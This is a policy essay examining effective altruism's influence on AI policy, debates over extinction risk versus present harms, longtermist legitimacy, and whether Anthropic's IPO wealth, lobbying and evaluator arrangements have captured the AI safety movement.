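### Whom should AI policy serve?

Critics on the left and right make much the same argument, that rich donors pay for a network of experts who get close to government and present their own worry as everybody's. The Daily Caller News Foundation retold Politico's findings as a story about a "left-wing billionaire-backed" foundation. In the New Republic article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) described EA as a creed that lets Silicon Valley's elite justify the oligarchy it wants to build.

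AlgorithmWatch and Sacks disagree about who loses from effective altruism's influence on AI policy. AlgorithmWatch points to people whom AI already harms, such as those facing algorithmic discrimination, and to citizens, who it thinks should have a say in how companies use AI. Sacks is concerned about the United States, which he sees as being in a race with China. A law that required companies to test hiring software for bias might therefore please AlgorithmWatch but seem to Sacks like another handicap in that race.

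Critics also disagree about the network's aims. In 2022, Kemp said that billionaires would never have backed MacAskill if he had argued for moratoriums on technologies such as facial recognition, and that longtermists thought nobody could impose a moratorium on AI. In 2026, Wang accused effective altruists of orchestrating a slowdown. Müller and Spielkamp wrote in 2025 that longtermism and EA attracted money partly because they fitted the political activity of the current US administration. By 2026, that administration was campaigning against EA. The movement may have changed, and it never had a single view, but critics who infer opposite aims from the same funding are probably guessing at some of them.

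The campaign is also evidence against EA's control, at least over the White House. If effective altruists had captured American AI policy, the president would hardly be calling their central concern a hoax. They may have more influence in Congress, where members of both parties have introduced safety bills, though introducing a bill takes much less influence than passing one.

### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

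Many critics on the left fear that talk of extinction draws concern away from bias, lost jobs and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three preregistered experiments on 10,800 people recruited online. They ran the experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else read five headlines with short introductions, either all about AI as a threat to humanity, all about its present harms, or all about its benefits. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter. The last experiment included all three ratings.

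The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they slightly raised it. Participants in the last experiment thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

One result did support the critics. In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses, the difference just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). It did not reappear in the larger June experiment.

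So the simplest version of the crowding-out claim is probably wrong. But a survey respondent can easily worry about two things at once, while a committee with time for one more hearing has to choose. The experiments measured what ordinary people thought just after reading a few headlines, not what officials put on their agendas or in their budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, makes the same distinction. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

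A better test would compare congressional offices that took a fellow with offices that wanted one but didn't get one. Researchers could count the hearings, bills and staff hours that each group devoted to extinction, discrimination and jobs. Critics of EA would then have a comparison similar to the one Alatas and colleagues had in Indonesia.

### Paid advice and public worry

Defenders of EA can reply that paying for policy advice is normal. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, helped fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration, and AI companies lobby for themselves. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the administration's own effort to promote AI. Defenders can argue that if everyone else with an interest in AI may pay for influence, people who worry that it might kill us should be allowed to as well.

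This reply works against critics who single out EA, but not against Kemp, who thinks nobody should use wealth to sway politics, however good the cause. Also, unlike lobbyists, fellows work inside an office and may help decide which lobbyists get a meeting. Offices could deal with part of the problem by publishing who pays each fellow.

Defenders can also point out that most Americans worry about AI. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2026 Politico poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire EA, argued in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026) that effective altruists are more in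 step with the public than the administration is.

These polls make it hard to argue that only a small elite worries about extinction, but they don't show that the public shares EA's priorities. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about 8 in 10 Americans thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and that nearly as many wanted the government to protect workers. Quinnipiac found much more worry about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll of 3,008 voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

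Effective altruists may have caused some of this worry. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at an EA conference, told AFP that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take AI safety very seriously today. He meant this as praise, though Wang might quote it as an admission. Political movements normally try to persuade voters in public. If effective altruists changed people's minds that way, the complaint against them is much weaker than if they had steered officials without voters knowing.

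### Who speaks for people not yet born?

Longtermists also reply that future people can't vote, lobby or protest, so policy will neglect them unless somebody alive speaks for them. This argument doesn't depend on polls. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, ask how far it can justify policies that present voters haven't chosen.

Barrett and Schmidt admit that there is a conflict between longtermist policy and political legitimacy. On common theories, a government's right to rule depends on the consent of the governed, on whether it can justify its laws to all reasonable citizens, or on whether it acts on the results of a fair democratic procedure. Citizens don't generally agree to longtermist policies or vote for them. Some longtermists might answer that the stakes are high enough to suspend the usual rules, as governments did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Barrett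 and Schmidt note that few theorists think a state can become legitimate just by doing enough good. They add that longtermists should fear a permanent state of emergency more than most people do, because it could let a bad government entrench itself for centuries.

A more modest answer is that preventing extinction also protects people alive now, so governments can justify it to present citizens without mentioning future ones. This is the best defence of the Horizon fellows' work on AI risk. The argument gives less support to policies that require large sacrifices from present people for the distant future.

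Barrett and Schmidt also consider whether democracy itself requires a voice for future people. One principle says that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, which seems to include future people. But today's policies change who will be born, so it is hard to say that a policy makes any particular future person better or worse off. Another principle gives a say to everyone bound by a decision. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman replies that we can't rule over future people, because they can repeal our laws. His argument holds for a tax code but is weaker for decisions that could lead to a disaster with no survivors.

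Someone would still have to choose who speaks for future people, as with panels that decide on grants. Some places have an ombudsperson for future generations, and the United Nations has considered a special envoy. Public bodies can appoint and replace such officials. Kemp said in 2022 that Ord had had privileged access to the office of the UN Secretary-General. Ord could use that access to present arguments about future people, but they gave him no mandate and will never be able to dismiss him if he gets their interests wrong.

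Kemp thinks many EA leaders are "epistocrats", who believe that the most knowledgeable people should rule. Barrett and Schmidt give a reason to doubt that this would work for long-term policy. Predicting a policy's effects over centuries is so hard that experts may not be much better at it than anyone else. If so, a large and varied group may do better than a small group of experts. Barrett and Schmidt leave open whether longtermism's reliance on billionaires is undemocratic, and whether longtermists could run their project more inclusively.

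Other people can also claim to speak for the future. Sacks could say that future Americans need their country to stay ahead of China, and AlgorithmWatch says that future generations will need strong democratic institutions. People who haven't been born can't choose between these spokespeople, so today's voters have to, and they need to know who funds each one.

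## Have AI companies captured the AI safety movement?

Some of the people who most fear advanced AI think the companies building it have too much influence over the movement that wants to restrain them. Their main example is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its founders left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021 to focus on safety. In 2022, two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, said Anthropic should build models close to the state of the art so that researchers could study their dangers, but shouldn't race ahead of other companies. As of 2026, investors value Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion.

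On 18 November 2026, the day Anthropic priced its initial public offering, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also object that in February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development even if other companies did not. Anthropic's reason was that a company that holds back alone loses ground to less responsible ones. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, along with some people who want AI to advance faster. In its newsletter *AISN #86* (2026), the center counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

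The statement is about Anthropic's conduct, and a company can be reckless without controlling its critics. A thousand people signed it, which is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't control its critics.

Williams (2026) came closer to alleging capture the next day. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams argues that effective altruists have become too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, which the Center for AI Safety publishes, so it isn't an independent second opinion. Only the complaint about ties to companies could be capture, since an effective altruist might believe that happy digital minds would be worthy successors to humanity without owning shares in Anthropic.

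The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, worries more about EA gaining power than about it losing its independence. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its IPO to bring EA "billions and billions of dollars". This description of Anthropic goes too far. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, was an early effective altruist but now keeps his distance from the movement, and many of its 5,300 employees presumably came for the work or the pay.

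### How the money comes back

Effective altruists have described the worry as a loop. EA persuaded people that AI safety was among the world's most important problems, and some of them took jobs at AI companies to work on it and received shares that became very valuable. They now plan to give some of that wealth to charities, including groups that evaluate AI companies or campaign for laws to restrain them. The loop fits Táíwò's account of elite capture well because nobody had to design it.

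The move from EA into AI companies is easy to document. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and helped lead Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to Daniela Amodei. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined that year too and explained his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. It is less clear how many of their colleagues came because of EA.

The wealth is real too, though much of it is still on paper. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its IPO, which ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) describes as a record for money raised. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of the staff take part in a donation programme. Anthropic adds three shares for every share that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share that a newer employee pledges. The table uses share counts and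 TechCrunch estimates that Canelakes cites, adjusted to the closing price on 23 November.

| Money | Value at $87.64 a share | What could delay or shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pledges | about $21 billion | Many staff can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match | about $49 billion | Its size depends on what staff pledge |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | about $74 billion | Anthropic owns the fund and has announced no timetable |
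| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | about $118 billion | The founders can change their minds, and may have to wait up to a year to sell |

None of this money has to go to AI safety. At least one founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). But a small share would be enough to change the field. If 5% of the $70 billion from staff and the match went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive $350 million a year, almost as much as Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025.

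Coefficient Giving has its own connection to Anthropic through Moskovitz, an early investor. AsiaOne reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. But if the non-profit kept the shares, it will still have more to give away when Anthropic does well.

Jacob Davis argues in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that the movement's money already circulates within it. Of roughly $840 million in Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants, he counts nearly $490 million for long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million for global health and development. His total is lower than the $1 billion or more that the foundation reports, so his database probably misses some grants. He thinks much of the money supports a small community of researchers and activists, and that AI safety can hardly be neglected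 when Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion. But that valuation reflects what investors will pay for a company that builds AI, and is weak evidence of how much anyone spends on checking or restraining it.

Davis's claim that safety research can improve the companies' products is stronger. One method he mentions, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It was supposed to make models safer, and it also made them more useful to customers. A donor who funds such work may be paying for research that a company would otherwise have to fund itself. That would subsidize the company, but it isn't necessarily capture, because the public may also benefit.

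The rest of the loop is inference, because nobody has shown that the new donors will mainly fund groups that oversee their employer, or that those groups will hold back as a result. People who share an office, friends and financial advisers may well prefer similar charities. They might pay for tests that fit into Anthropic's safety policy and pass over a group that wants Anthropic to stop. But thousands of employees can also disagree with each other and with their bosses. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for a slowdown that could have cost them money.

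Some effective altruists would call a group captured once its funding makes it less able to publish findings that could hurt its funder, even if it has never had any. They compare such a group to an institute that evaluates a drug company's products with the company's money. The comparison is a good reason to want other funders, but it shows only a conflict of interest. To show capture, a critic would also need evidence that the public is getting worse protection than it otherwise would.

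### Anthropic's money in politics

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials consider, and 13 named advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten named academic capture, in which companies' money steers research, and nine named information management, in which companies control what outsiders learn. Seven thought officials might defer to industry because of its status, and seven named influence over the media. These counts don't measure how often companies use each channel or how well it works.

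Anthropic's advocacy is the easiest to see. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The group's opponents have more money. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict AI laws, was starting with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta has also set up its own political committees. The Trump administration attacks EA for promoting AI "doom", as Forlini reported, so supporters of regulation have few other allies with this much money.

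Anthropic has spent $40 million asking for rules on its own industry, which is unusual for a company. It may sincerely want regulation, and it may also want rules that it finds acceptable. The second possibility became harder to dismiss in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. AI model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, a provision that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite.

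Drafting a bill is agenda-setting as Wei and colleagues' experts meant it. Lawmakers who start from a company's text may spend their time adjusting its details and never discuss a stricter alternative. But in this case a stricter bill already existed, and safety advocates publicly attacked Anthropic's version. If the company had captured them, they would more likely have kept quiet or praised it. The episode is better evidence that Anthropic tried to influence regulation than that it controls the safety movement.

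Information management and status matter more inside the movement. Outside researchers can study Anthropic's unreleased models only on terms the company accepts. The company can also offer safety researchers far more than a charity can. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) describes technical safety work at some employers as an exciting, high-status role with starting pay of around $1 million a year, including shares. He says someone who campaigns publicly for tougher laws earns much less and gets "a lot more hate".

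### Changing companies from inside

Many safety researchers think they can do more good inside a company than outside it. Employees see unreleased models and can object to a decision before the public knows about it. This answers critics who assume that anyone who joins Anthropic has switched sides.

An employee who holds shares in an AI company still has a financial interest in it. Carlsmith planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave Anthropic or see its shares fall, but he acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why he would accept shares at all, arguing that someone whose job includes evaluating Claude's character should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that further training was unsafe. Paying such people only in cash would deal with much of this problem, though they would still have a salary and colleagues to lose.

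Companies can also use shares to discourage criticism directly. In 2024 journalists revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their shares unless they signed exit papers promising not to disparage the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after the reports. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, had refused to sign, although the shares made up a large part of his family's wealth. His refusal shows that a determined insider can resist this pressure, but few people would take that risk, and a movement shouldn't have to depend on those who would.

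It is hard to tell how much insiders have achieved at Anthropic. They may have prevented bad decisions that nobody outside heard about. They did not prevent the company from dropping its commitments to pause, and some of them probably agreed with its reasons.

### Paying your own critics

Anthropic's staff can give to whomever they like, including groups that want to slow Anthropic down. If a donor keeps funding such a group after it criticizes the company, that is good evidence against capture. Governments and older foundations also fund AI safety work, so critics can seek money elsewhere.

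A group that depends on gifts of Anthropic shares can have a financial conflict of interest even if no donor ever interferes. If it persuaded Congress to pause the training of new models, the share price would probably fall, and so would the group's future income. And as with FTX, a movement that relies on one company's fortune would lose much of its budget if the company failed.

Another problem is that Anthropic's founders could become major funders of AI safety without giving up much control over the company. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the seven founders planned to hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share. A founder could give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how to cast those votes. A separate trust can appoint most of the board, which limits the founders' power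 over the company but not over their donations.

### Evaluators inside the building

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, has some protection against censorship. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. These terms are a good answer to the fear that Anthropic would bury an embarrassing result. The redactions matter less if METR can say publicly when it thinks Anthropic has redacted something important.

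Anthropic compared the six to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. By law, a bank can't make its examiners leave, but METR works at Anthropic by agreement, so an evaluator who wants to come back next year has a reason to soften criticism. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. A law that gave evaluators a right of entry would reduce this dependence, and public funding would reduce it further.

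### A wider agenda for EA

MacAskill worries that AI safety is absorbing effective altruism. He writes that AI safety groups often displace EA groups on university campuses. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a similar trend, in which people who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety.

He wants EA to keep working on global health and animal welfare and to add neglected questions about a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He doesn't want the movement to fade away or return to those two causes alone. The new questions include whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, how AI might help a small group seize power, and how to preserve democracy. He suggests that about 15% of people in the movement should work mainly on causes outside its usual list, rising to 30% or more.

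Taking up the new causes MacAskill proposes would make it harder for any one company's idea of safety to become the movement's whole agenda. Research on how people could use AI to seize power might lead effective altruists to examine AI companies as possible culprits. But most of these causes still concern AI, and MacAskill expects much of the money to come from people who own shares in AI companies. He treats these billions mainly as an opportunity and discusses how to spend them well. The movement could study many new problems and still avoid the conclusions that would most upset its donors.

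### What would count as evidence?

The clearest sign of capture would be donors dropping groups soon after those groups criticised the donors' employer. One such case would prove little, since grants end for many reasons, but a pattern across dozens of groups would be hard to explain as coincidence. Softened findings are harder to detect because the public sees only the final report. Evaluators could keep dated drafts and let an outside auditor compare them with what they published. Researchers could also check whether evaluators who depend on company money reach milder conclusions about the same model than evaluators who don't.

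Effective altruists who worry about the loop have proposed some tests. One is whether, within five years, more than 40% of the money for AI safety non-profits comes from Anthropic shares. That would establish dependence. Another is whether groups that recommend binding limits on AI grow more slowly than other groups. Slow growth would be ambiguous, because a donor might sincerely think that a campaign for a pause is hopeless or mistaken. Comparing the same group's income before and after it called for limits would give better evidence.

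The restrictions on selling shares could help researchers separate the effect of the money from the effects of other changes in AI. Many of Anthropic's staff will be able to give away most of their shares from around spring 2027, and charities did not choose that date. Researchers could compare groups that hope for this money with groups that can't accept it, such as government institutes. If only the groups hoping for money soften their demands around that time, the money is the most likely cause. Some of them may already be softening their demands in anticipation, so researchers would need to compare against what those groups were saying well before Anthropic went public.
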